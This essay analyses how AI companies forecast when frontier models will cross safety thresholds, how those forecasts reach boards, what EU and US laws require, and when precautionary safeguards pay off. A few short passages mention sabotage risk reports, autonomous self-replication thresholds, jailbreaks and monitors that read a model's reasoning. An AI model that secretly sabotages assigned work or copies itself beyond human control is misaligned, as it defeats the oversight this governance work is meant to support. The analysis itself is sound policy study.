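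There is also good evidence that forecasters share mistakes. In METR's experiment, the developers, economists and machine-learning experts all expected a speed-up. In the biology study, specialists and superforecasters both expected progress to come later than it did. Averaging forecasts cancels out errors in opposite directions, but here it would have left most of the error in place. The evidence on why the forecasters agreed is weaker. They may have relied on the same public information, or found it hard to imagine a model much better than those they had used.

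Vague definitions have made several forecasts less useful. *AI and Biological Risk* records the odds on a forecasting platform after OpenAI and Anthropic had both applied their stricter safeguards. Forecasters gave a 65% chance that OpenAI would report a High score for biological weapons by the end of 2025, and a 37% chance that Anthropic would announce an ASL-3 system. There was little doubt by then about what the companies had done, so the forecasters were probably unsure whether safeguards applied as a precaution would count, although some of the odds may have been out of date.

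Rewriting a threshold can also make it impossible to score earlier forecasts. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so the 40% forecast can't be checked. The new framework also moved help for experts developing new biological threats from High to Critical. Anthropic's revisions of its threshold for automated AI research have the same effect. A better definition can be worth more than a scored forecast, but forecasters lose the chance to learn from predictions they made under the old wording.

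Benchmarks can change while people are forecasting scores on them. Most OSWorld tasks changed in July 2025, and the final RE-Bench result covered only five of the original seven tasks. OpenAI measured o3 at about 24% on FrontierMath, while Epoch AI's figure was closer to 19%, so a five-point forecast error may reflect who ran the test.

Commercial incentives could plausibly bias threshold forecasts in either direction, but there is little direct evidence of their effect. A forecast that the next model will cross a threshold can lead to expensive security work and a delayed launch, which gives managers a reason to prefer low forecasts. But a public warning also advertises how powerful the next model will be, and companies rarely suffer for warning too early, though they may look careless if they fail to warn. Google's internal prediction markets showed optimism about projects finishing on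 time, but nobody has published comparable data on capability thresholds.

Many respondents to the AI 2025 survey expected companies not to publish strong hacking results, which made their Cybench forecasts less accurate. Outsiders can evidently overestimate how much companies conceal. The result does not show that companies report everything, since unpublished scores could not have counted.

Secrecy probably makes forecasting errors last longer. Anthropic shares its full assessment with its outside testers, but it keeps some of its biological test results and the scores it considers dangerous from the public. It does so with good reason, because the details might help someone build a weapon, but this leaves few independent experts who can tell the company when its assumptions are wrong. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 survey suggests that such criticism helps, though one review cannot show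 how often secrecy leads to bad forecasts.

### Forecasts that somebody could score

The easiest improvement would be to attach a probability and a date to each warning. Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. It could instead have given, for example, a 60% chance that it would release such a model by August 31, 2025. The company would then have had to decide whether it meant 20% or 70%, which matters to the people hiring security staff. Publishing the number would not have revealed anything about how to build a weapon.

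The company would also need to fix in advance what counts as a crossing. It could ask one question about ability and another about its own decision, for example:

- Will a model's users score at least 2.8 times as high as people without it in the same weapons-planning trial?
- Will the company release a model with ASL-3 safeguards?

For Opus 4, the answer to the first question would have been no and the answer to the second yes. A 60% forecast on each would have given squared errors of 0.36 and 0.16. Keeping the questions separate would prevent a sensible precaution from being mistaken for proof that the company had predicted the model's abilities correctly. Anthropic's upper mark for the trial, a fivefold gain, would have made a poor question because the group without the model scored about 25%. A fivefold gain would have meant a score of about 125%, which is impossible unless the scale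 went beyond full marks.

If the company rewrites a threshold, it could ask someone to judge old forecasts under the old wording. Where that is impossible, it should publish how many forecasting questions were voided. Otherwise, revisions might gradually remove its worst forecasts from the record, even if nobody intended this.

Forecasts about unreleased models are often too sensitive to publish, but a company can prove later what it predicted. It would write the forecast in a file and publish the file's cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters it. After the launch, it would release the file so that anyone could recompute the hash and check that it matches. The file should contain a long random string, because outsiders could otherwise work out the forecast early by testing every percentage from 0 to 100 until one produced the right hash. The company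 would also have to number its hashed forecasts and eventually release them all, because otherwise it could hash one forecast of 10% and another of 90%, then release only the more accurate one.

A sealed record helps most if someone outside the company scores it. The scorer would need to see the test results and have the right to publish a disagreement, as METR had in practice when it reviewed Anthropic's survey. The AI Futures Project's grading shows that forecasters can be candid about their own errors, but its predictions were public, so any reader could have caught a flattering grade, which wouldn't be possible with a confidential forecast. Independent scoring is probably the hardest of these remedies for a company to accept, and it is the only one that directly addresses the company's interest in the result.

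Models rarely cross safety thresholds, so most of the record would have to come from forecasts of test scores. OpenAI already runs safety tests early and regularly while training a frontier model. If staff forecast three test scores at each of four points in training for five models a year, they would make 60 forecasts. These would provide less evidence than 60 independent forecasts, since a model that surprises people on one test will often surprise them on others. But within a year or two, the company could see whether its staff regularly underestimated progress. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, AI Futures Project says its team found it useful to record its 2025 predictions and compare them with what happened, and invites people to do the same for 2026.

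Scoring can also give forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes there is a 30% chance that a model will cross a threshold can expect a Brier score of 0.21 if they forecast 30%, and 0.25 if they forecast 10% or 50%. Staff rewarded for low scores therefore have no reason to misreport their estimates, unless they care more about pleasing a manager who wants to launch.

The Brier score penalizes errors in both directions equally, even though they have different consequences for safety. A forecast of 10% for a model that crosses the threshold and a forecast of 90% for one that stays below it both score 0.81. In the first case, a dangerous model may be ready before its safeguards are, while in the second the company has spent money on safeguards too early. An outside scorer should therefore report missed crossings and false alarms separately, because a company can have a good average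 score and still tend to predict crossings too late.

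## How forecasts reach executives and boards

An accurate forecast is of little use unless it reaches people who can delay a launch or pay for safeguards early. AI companies name these people in their safety frameworks but write much less about which forecasts those people should see.

### Anthropic's 2025 route

Under version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic's staff made informal forecasts during each comprehensive assessment and then wrote a Capability Report. Anthropic required this report to document the findings, argue that each threshold was sufficiently far away, and recommend whether to deploy the model. Anthropic did not specify how prominently the forecasts should appear. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the argument succeeded and settled any deployment questions. When a model needed ASL-3 protections, they also received a Safeguards Report.

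Staff and outside experts could comment on a report, but in ordinary cases these comments were mainly meant to improve later assessments. For high-stakes issues, the two officers would "likely" ask for comments before deciding. If the officers chose to deploy the model, they had to share their decision, the report and all the feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust "before moving forward". The board and the trust could therefore object before a launch, but Anthropic did not need their consent and did not promise them a minimum time to read the report.

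Under Anthropic's first policy, the board approved tests that were fixed in advance. The company dropped this approach in October 2024, explaining that its most accurate tests changed too often for board approval to be practical. That explanation is reasonable, but the board no longer helped set the standard for a test and instead received the officers' conclusion that a model had met it.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy itself, and the board still approves them after consulting the trust. Directors therefore have more say over how Anthropic defines a threshold than over whether a particular model has reached it. The trust also elects some of Anthropic's directors, a power that does not come from the safety policy.

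### What changed in version 3.4

Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic's experts draft each Risk Report. Colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve the report and any development or deployment plans that depend on it. After approving the report, they must "promptly" share it, their decision and the internal feedback with the board and the trust. The policy no longer includes an earlier promise to do so before moving forward.

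Since April 2026, Anthropic has also had to brief the trust regularly on model training, test results, safeguards and risk analyses. These briefings could give the trust early notice that a model is approaching a threshold, although they need not include forecasts.

The two officers cannot approve a Risk Report on their own if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. The board and the trust must both give explicit approval. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that a company's models add relatively little danger because other developers' models already pose similar risks. For example, the officers would need approval from both bodies if Anthropic concluded that the industry's AI models had made biological attacks much more likely, but wanted to release a new model because three competitors already offered equally capable ones.

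When Anthropic justifies a decision partly by marginal risk and considers the industry-wide risk high, its Risk Report must cover what the company knows about how its "current and future model capabilities" compare with those of competitors. An ordinary Risk Report does not need to include such a forecast.

The officers' estimate of the risk can therefore determine who makes the decision. They can approve the report themselves if they judge the absolute risk to be low, but they need two more approvals if they judge it to be high and rely on the comparison with competitors. An underestimate could lead to a bad decision and also keep that decision away from the people most likely to question it. Anthropic does not specify who determines whether marginal risk plays a "major" role, but the Responsible Scaling Officer generally makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy.

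Under a footnote in the 2025 policy, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic's additional contribution to the risk would be small. The footnote was attached to the rule on policy changes, which required the board to consult the trust before approving them. The newer rule requires the trust's approval.

### Who can order an outside review

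Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that Anthropic judges to have crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out too much for a reader to meaningfully assess the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each decide independently that the public version leaves out too much.

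The trust can also request a public or private review when neither condition applies. The review can cover the whole report or just some sections, so the trust could have an outsider check the evidence for a single claim about how far away a threshold is. As thezvi noted, the trust did not use this power for the August 2026 report. Such a review might find problems like those METR raised about the staff survey earlier that year.

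Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting the board, but the trust must approve them. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individual reviewers must not have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic also wants reviewers whose income and reputation do not depend entirely on working with AI companies. Reviewers get the full text except for what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, though Anthropic may divide the sections among several reviewers. They assess the reasoning, explain any disagreements and recommend ways to reduce the risk. They also judge whether the redactions in the public version are justified.

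The reviewers, however, may receive the report up to a week after the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them for public comments within 30 days of receipt. The comments may therefore arrive 37 days after the directors first see the report, and by then the officers have already approved it. This makes it easier for a review to correct the next decision than the current one. Anthropic hopes that reviewers will eventually finish the full review before the board and the trust consider the report.

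### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

At OpenAI, staff compile test results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude that a model has or has not reached a threshold, or ask for more research. It also reviews a separate report on the safeguards and recommends what to do. Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive or a designee makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk.

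The group has little formal independence. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot block a launch by delaying its recommendation. The group may ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence but doesn't have to.

An appendix to the framework lets the group recommend longer-term changes or investments "forecasted to be necessary for upcoming models" to keep risks acceptable. An analyst who expects a future model to need a year of security work could raise this through the group before the model exists. But OpenAI does not set a schedule for these recommendations or require the group to pass them on to the board.

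According to OpenAI (2025), the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees major model releases, dates from May 2024. Under the framework, the committee can see how the process works, review decisions and demand reports from leadership. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course. However, directors must know enough to use these powers, and a reversal may come after the model is already in use. The first version of the framework gave the board a veto, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). Under that version, the board also received monthly reports that included forecasts.

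Like Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's has a provision for when competitors have weaker safeguards. OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must publicly acknowledge the change, determine that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor, but it does not need special approval from the board.

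OpenAI is replacing this framework, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 18. OpenAI said it was doing so because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dated back to 2023 (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). In late September, it was also working on a framework for its safety practices during training (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). As of early December 2026, Version 2 is still the latest edition of the Preparedness Framework known to be public.

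OpenAI still uses the old levels. Its *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, designated Astra the company's first Critical model under the existing framework. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating in November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. In April 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It may have prepared new safeguards by September, but it had not published an updated framework when Astra became Critical.

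OpenAI described its current process in *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves it unclear which ones the group must see. The Safety and Security Committee, now part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees the determinations.

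Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four outside organisations as embedded assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They examine how well OpenAI's models are aligned with its intentions, and how well its safeguards and monitoring work. The arrangements cover publication, conflicts of interest, disputes and conversations with employees. Such access could help outsiders spot a weak risk assessment, but the announced subjects do not include forecasting when the next model will cross a threshold.

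### Google DeepMind's internal councils

Google DeepMind has relied on internal committees. Under the February 2025 version of its framework, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" had to approve a plan for responding to an alert threshold. The framework's examples were the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and a compliance council at Google. The AGI Safety Council also reviewed how the company carried out the framework.

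Several people with different jobs may therefore examine a plan before Google DeepMind acts on it. But that version of the framework gave no vote to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, or to any outside body comparable to Anthropic's trust. It also did not specify what would happen if the councils disagreed.

### What a board can see

The following table compares what directors receive under the rules of Anthropic and OpenAI.

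| Rules | What the board receives | When | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Reports from the Preparedness team | Monthly | Changes in risk levels, in no fixed format |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A view of the process, and any reports it demands | Not fixed | None required |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Capability Report, internal and outside feedback | Before deployment | Informal estimates from the assessment, in no fixed format |
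| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk Report and internal feedback | After the officers approve it | Future capabilities, if the case rests partly on marginal risk |

None of these rules requires a probability, a range of dates or a list of individual forecasts. Directors may still receive them, but the companies have not published any examples.

Disagreement can reach Anthropic's board through internal feedback on draft reports, which is better than the board receiving only the officers' verdict. But that feedback may not include dissenting forecasts, because an engineer might correct errors in a report without being asked how likely the next model is to cross a safety threshold. OpenAI documents the Safety Advisory Group's decision and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation. It does not require the group to record minority views or send them to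 the board.

Summaries can leave out a lot of useful information. A director who read only the Risk Report's account of the Opus 4.6 survey would not have learned that five people had first given a more worrying answer. A board paper could report the five forecasts in the earlier pooling example, which ranged from 2% to 60%, as "unlikely", as "about 13%" or as five separate numbers. Only the separate numbers would prompt a director to ask what the person who forecast 60% had seen.

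Directors also need to know how old the evidence is. A Risk Report describes Anthropic's models on a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may be six months away, so the evidence could be about 213 days old by the time it is replaced. If time horizons double every 131 days, as in METR's January estimate for models since 2023, they would roughly triple in that time (2^(213 ÷ 131) = 3.1). Anthropic reduces this problem by publishing a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research.

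A one-page board paper could help directors plan ahead, though this is a suggestion and not a documented practice. It would give the dates by which staff think a model has a 10% and a 50% chance of crossing a safety threshold, the individual forecasts behind those dates, the strongest argument from someone who disagrees, and the date by which the company must start work on safeguards.

### Executive discretion or independent approval

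Executives can act quickly, which matters when test results change the assessment of a model within days, as they did for Astra. They also have the most information, since a chief executive can question the people who ran the tests, while most directors would need someone to explain the results. Tests also become outdated quickly, so a rule that seemed precise a year ago may now block a harmless model or allow a dangerous one.

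The need for speed is a better reason to let executives pause than to let them proceed. A company may have to stop a training run within hours, but it can usually delay a launch by a few days to get a second opinion, even if the delay costs it money.

Executives also have a conflict of interest. They are responsible for revenue and launch dates, and at OpenAI and Anthropic they choose or approve the process that produces the evidence. Cowgill and Zitzewitz reported that managers had internal prediction markets closed or restricted after unwelcome forecasts. Those managers faced a similar incentive. No comparable case involving a capability threshold is public.

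thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, identifies flexibility as the fundamental design principle of the 2026 rewrite. He also argues that the rewrite broke promises on which people had relied when making important decisions. Flexible rules depend heavily on the judgement of those who apply them, so the lack of any public record of scored forecasts weakens the case for executive discretion.

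Requiring a second approval can stop more dangerous models, but it can also hold back more harmless ones. Suppose, for illustration, that executives wrongly approve 20% of the models that have crossed a threshold and wrongly hold back 10% of those that have not. A board with the same error rates must also approve every launch. If the board's mistakes are independent of the executives' mistakes, the two approvals together let through only 4% of the dangerous models (0.2 × 0.2) but hold back 19% of the harmless ones (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If the directors repeat the executives' mistakes because they have read the same summary, the figures stay at 20% and 10%.

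Independent approval is therefore worthwhile mainly when directors have their own sources of information, such as outside reviewers or direct access to the forecasters. A company could also limit delays by letting executives pause on their own and requiring independent consent only when they want to proceed despite a forecast above an agreed level. Anthropic's rule on marginal risk has a similar structure, but whether it applies depends on the type of argument rather than on a probability.

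Anthropic believes its recommendations for the industry would work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are adequate. OpenAI made a related proposal on December 1, 2026. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI wants companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to exceed a set capability limit. Companies would have to forecast when a model would exceed the limit to know when the proof was due. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

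### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice contains the clearest duty to forecast. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories must define risk tiers and estimate when they reasonably expect to have a model beyond the highest tier their existing models have reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other developers. Signatories must also explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

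The company includes these estimates in the framework it gives to the European Commission's AI Office. European regulators may therefore receive a more explicit forecast than either OpenAI or Anthropic requires for its own directors. The Code also requires companies to assign responsibility for overseeing and managing the risks. OpenAI's public framework for legal compliance has sections on these responsibilities and on risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

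Unlike the Code, the AI Act is binding. It requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of training a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 computing operations, or of learning that it will do so. A company may also have to forecast to meet this requirement, but computing use is much easier to predict than how dangerous a model will be, because the company plans its computing budget in advance.

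California's Senate Bill 53 has no comparable duty to estimate dates. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and describe the internal governance that ensures they do. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months.

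The California law also requires large developers to let employees anonymously report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and to share these reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly. An employee could use this process to warn the board that managers were ignoring a dangerous model, but probably not to argue that a threshold was six months closer than the official estimate.

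New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will also require large developers to publish frameworks without requiring them to predict when a model will cross a threshold. GovAI points out that the two state laws and the EU's AI Act built on the companies' voluntary frameworks.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish under it. If a framework includes a promise to forecast, that promise could become enforceable, with penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. This may discourage companies from making the promise. They can also put more ambitious commitments in other documents. Anthropic, for example, addresses the bill's requirements in a separate compliance framework and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

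## Deciding on stricter measures when crossing cannot be ruled out

Executives and directors often receive an assessment whose tests don't establish whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The company's next step then depends on who has the burden of proof and on how the consequences of acting too early compare with those of acting too late.

### The rule-out standard

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), if the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Anthropic would upgrade the model to ASL-3 safeguards and assess it again to confirm that the model did not need the next level, ASL-4.

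To rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic needed a compelling account of the most likely and most damaging ways to misuse it, and strong evidence from tests that it lacked the necessary skills. Its researchers also had to try and fail to get useful help from the model with the resources of a realistic attacker. They tested versions without safety training, because a refusal would be weak evidence of safety when an attacker might jailbreak or steal the model.

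Suppose a company considers a model safe if novices who use it score less than 2.8 times as high on a weapons-planning exercise as novices without it. A trial finds that they score 2.5 times as high, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 3.5. Because the interval includes 2.8, the trial does not show whether the model is over or under the limit. A company that needs proof of danger before it acts would keep its ordinary safeguards, while one that acts whenever it cannot rule out a crossing would adopt stricter ones.

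The rule-out standard also gives companies a reason to improve their tests. If a company adopts stricter safeguards only after proof of danger, it can avoid them by testing little, since weak tests rarely prove anything. Under the rule-out standard, weak tests leave the company with the stricter safeguards. Anthropic expected the standard to matter for some time, writing in a footnote that there might be "a substantial period" in which models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but it still could not rule out the risk.

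OpenAI has also applied stricter safeguards several times without proof that a model had crossed.

### When acting early is worth the cost

Let p be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, C the cost of introducing safeguards early, and L the loss that the safeguards would avert if the model has crossed. Acting early costs C whether or not the model has crossed. Waiting costs nothing if it has not and L if it has, so the expected cost of waiting is p × L. Acting early is cheaper when

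p × L > C, which means p > C ÷ L

If C is 1 and L is 8, the company should act when the probability exceeds 12.5%, the action level in the earlier example of five pooled forecasts. At a probability of 20%, the expected loss from waiting is 1.6, which is more than C, so the company should act now. At 5%, the expected loss is 0.4, which is less than C.

C includes only the extra cost of acting now. If the company expects to need the same safeguards next year, acting early mostly brings the spending forward. If that reduces C from 1 to 0.25, the action level falls to about 3%.

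This calculation and the rule-out standard can lead to different decisions. Suppose staff think the probability is 8% on average, but their evidence is so limited that they could not refute a colleague who said 25%. The calculation favours waiting, while the rule-out standard favours stricter measures. The extra caution makes sense as an allowance for bias, because the company that produces the estimate also profits from a low one, but expected costs alone don't justify it.

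### How lead time changes the answer

The calculation so far assumes that the company can switch on the safeguards immediately. If they take months to build, the company has to use the probability that a model will have crossed the threshold by the time they are ready. Suppose staff put that probability at 2% today, 6% in three months, 15% in six months and 30% in nine months. If it rises steadily between those dates, it reaches 12.5% after about 5.2 months.

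| Time needed to build safeguards | Probability of crossing by the time they are ready, if work starts today | When work should start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | In 5.2 months |
| 3 months | 6% | In 2.2 months |
| 6 months | 15% | 0.8 months ago |
| 9 months | 30% | 3.8 months ago |

If stricter measures take six months to put in place, the company is already late in starting on them, even though there is only a 2% chance that it has a dangerous model today.

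A credible promise to pause makes early action less urgent. If the company would stop work on a dangerous model until its safeguards were ready, acting late would lead to a pause instead of the loss L. If the pause counts as a loss of 4, the action level rises from 12.5% to 25%. Temporary measures can also shorten the lead time. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could block certain answers, send some questions to a weaker model, or store the weights on an isolated network, provided these measures gave the same assurance as the full standard. If no temporary measure was adequate, it would withdraw the model or, for a security problem, delete the weights.

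### Why the loss is hard to agree on

For a catastrophe, L depends on how likely an attack is, how much damage it would do, and how much of that damage the safeguards would prevent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's biology study, the biologists' median estimates implied that a model as good as a top virology team would add 1.2 percentage points to the annual risk of a catastrophe, while the superforecasters' estimates implied 0.32 points.

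Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, that one company's safeguards would prevent a tenth of the added risk for a year, and that adopting them early would cost $150 million. On the biologists' figures, the safeguards would avert an expected loss of $1.2 billion if the model had crossed the threshold, so the company should act once the probability that it has crossed reaches 12.5%. On the superforecasters' figures, they would avert $320 million, and the company should act at 47%. If the catastrophe cost $10 trillion, these probabilities would fall to 1.25% and 4.7%.

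A company could therefore get almost any action level by picking which estimate of the loss to use. The loss from human extinction might be so large that the action level falls below 0.01%. Nobody can tell whether the probability of crossing the threshold is above or below a level that low, so a company following the formula would apply strict safeguards to nearly every model.

The company also bears most of C, while most of L would fall on other people. If it counted only the quarter of L that it would bear, an action level of 12.5% would rise to 50%. This is a good reason for someone outside the company to examine its assumptions about the loss as well as its forecast.

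### Four precautionary decisions

Anthropic and OpenAI have made at least four public decisions of this kind.

| Model and date | Evidence at the time | Measure | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Clear improvement in biology, but no proof of crossing | ASL-3 protections | In February 2026, Anthropic still could not show that the risk was high or low |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | No definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm | Treated as High in biology | General evidence that AI helps novices, but no verdict on this model |
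| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | First model to reach all three of OpenAI's preset cyber scores | Treated as High in cybersecurity | OpenAI rated later models High, and could not rule out Critical for Astra |
| Astra, August 2026 | Several days of strong test results, and expert assessments | Stricter controls on development | OpenAI designated it Critical on September 1 |

Anthropic tested several versions of Claude Opus 4 from different points in training and compiled all their scores in the report for its decision-makers. One team wrote the assessment and another criticised it. Anthropic ruled out that the model needed ASL-4 but could not clearly rule out that it needed ASL-3. It released the model with ASL-3 measures, calling this a "precautionary, provisional action". The new safeguards blocked every harmful answer when Anthropic reran the biology prompts from one of its safety tests.

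Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that deciding early to apply these measures let the company develop, test and refine them before it needed them.

Further research had still not settled whether the precaution was necessary nine months later, so waiting for proof in May 2025 would have delayed it at least that long. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

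OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent also remains hard to judge. The UK AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a feasible virus protocol. This finding makes the precaution look reasonable, but it does not show that ChatGPT agent had crossed OpenAI's threshold.

The case for the GPT-5.3-Codex decision is stronger, because cyber capabilities kept improving. OpenAI rated subsequent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Six months after taking the precaution, it could not rule out the level above High. Even if GPT-5.3-Codex was slightly below High, applying the safeguards early gave OpenAI experience it soon needed.

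OpenAI was still developing Astra when it announced on August 7 that it could not rule out Critical capability in the model. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of its weights, and moved tests into isolated environments. Automated monitors read the model's written reasoning wherever it worked as an agent, and could trigger a security response to interrupt risky actions. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

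Twenty-five days later, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company planned to release the model soon but limit its most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers.

Astra is the only one of the four models whose developer later found that it had crossed the relevant threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that finding before introducing its new controls, it would have worked on a Critical model for more than three weeks without them. In 2025, OpenAI had promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. In August, it paused only the work that fell short of the new controls, and it did not explain in its announcement whether these were the safeguards it had promised.

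These cases cannot show how often companies wrongly conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold, because outsiders cannot tell a wrongly cleared model from a safe one.

### Claude Opus 4.6

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but that it was becoming harder to rule out a crossing with confidence. The company also published a sabotage risk report, which assesses the danger that a model with harmful goals of its own would secretly undermine the work people give it.

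When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it had promised to write such a report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Because Opus 4.6 already had ASL-3 security, Anthropic took most of the precautions it would have needed if the model had crossed the threshold, while maintaining that it had not.

This was a sensible decision because the security was already in place. The extra work was mainly writing the report, and even a small probability of crossing justified it. It is less clear whether Anthropic met its own standard for ruling out a crossing, because its main evidence was the staff survey, which METR considered weak. Read strictly, the policy would probably have required Anthropic to treat the threshold as crossed.

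The distinction would matter more at a threshold with expensive safeguards. A company can report on a risk without reducing the risk, and it can publish the report even if it has not finished the security measures that crossing the threshold would require.

### The costs of precaution

Safeguards take staff away from other work, and classifiers sometimes block legitimate questions from biologists or security researchers. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that these burdens had been manageable when it implemented the ASL-3 standard, and that it had built more accurate classifiers because of the policy. Early precautions can also have benefits beyond the company that takes them. Anthropic credited its framework with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months, and noted that some companies had since built comparable classifiers for biological weapons.

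Higher security levels could be far more burdensome. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that defines five levels of security for model weights. RAND considers the highest level, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible". A company that had to reach such a level before continuing might have to stop for years. If this raised C from 1 to 20 while L stayed at 8, the company would not act even if it were certain that the model had crossed the threshold. But L would probably be larger too, since the more demanding safeguards are meant for more dangerous models.

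Competition can also make a precaution seem pointless. Suppose four companies have equally dangerous models, each could protect its own at a cost of 1, and protecting all four would avert a loss of 32. Together, they should act when the probability of that loss exceeds 12.5% (4 ÷ 32). But if an attacker can use any unprotected model, a company that acts alone averts nothing, so it has no reason to act at any probability. All four models could therefore remain unprotected even though each company reasoned correctly from its own position. Real attackers may not be able to switch between models so easily, in which case acting alone is more worthwhile than this example suggests.

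Critics of precaution also worry that people will learn to ignore frequent alarms. If a company's forecasts are well calibrated and it acts when the chance of crossing a threshold is exactly 12.5%, seven out of eight precautions will prove unnecessary. A government told only that the company has activated stricter safeguards cannot tell whether the company has found a dangerous model or merely failed to prove that one is safe. Anthropic, for example, had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and competitors to act, but found that its own uncertainty made its public case weak.

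OpenAI's two announcements about Astra suggest a remedy. It first said that it could not rule out Astra crossing the threshold, and later that it believed the model had crossed it, so readers could tell the precaution from the finding. Adding a probability to each announcement would make the difference clearer. A false alarm also damages a company's credibility less if the company promptly explains what it has learned, as Google DeepMind did when further analysis convinced it that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had not reached a critical level.

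### Changing a threshold as it approaches

When a model nears a threshold, a company that has discretion can change the threshold or the safeguards attached to it. Anthropic has made several such changes and published its reasons for them.

In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded its threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Reaching the threshold would now lead to more tests and faster preparation, rather than automatically requiring stricter safeguards. Anthropic said it no longer thought that abilities at the original level called for those safeguards, known as ASL-3. The same revision added a threshold for AI research, so the policy did not become weaker in every respect.

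Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but it dropped the promise in March 2025. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a 2025 article, points out that the company then released Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having publicly defined ASL-4. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels, so keeping the promise would have added needless complexity. This is a fair reason to reorganise the levels, but without a description of the next safeguards, nobody could estimate how long they would take to build.

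Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, effective May 14, 2025, the month it released Opus 4. It argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from a theft. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic made the standard easier to meet just before applying it for the first time, and outsiders could not tell how much the approaching launch had influenced the decision.

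### The 2026 rewrite as a test case

The February 2026 rewrite went much further. It came two weeks after Anthropic reported that crossing the entry-level researcher threshold was getting hard to rule out. Version 3.4 has no such threshold, but it does address misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, the danger that the old threshold's written case was meant to cover. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

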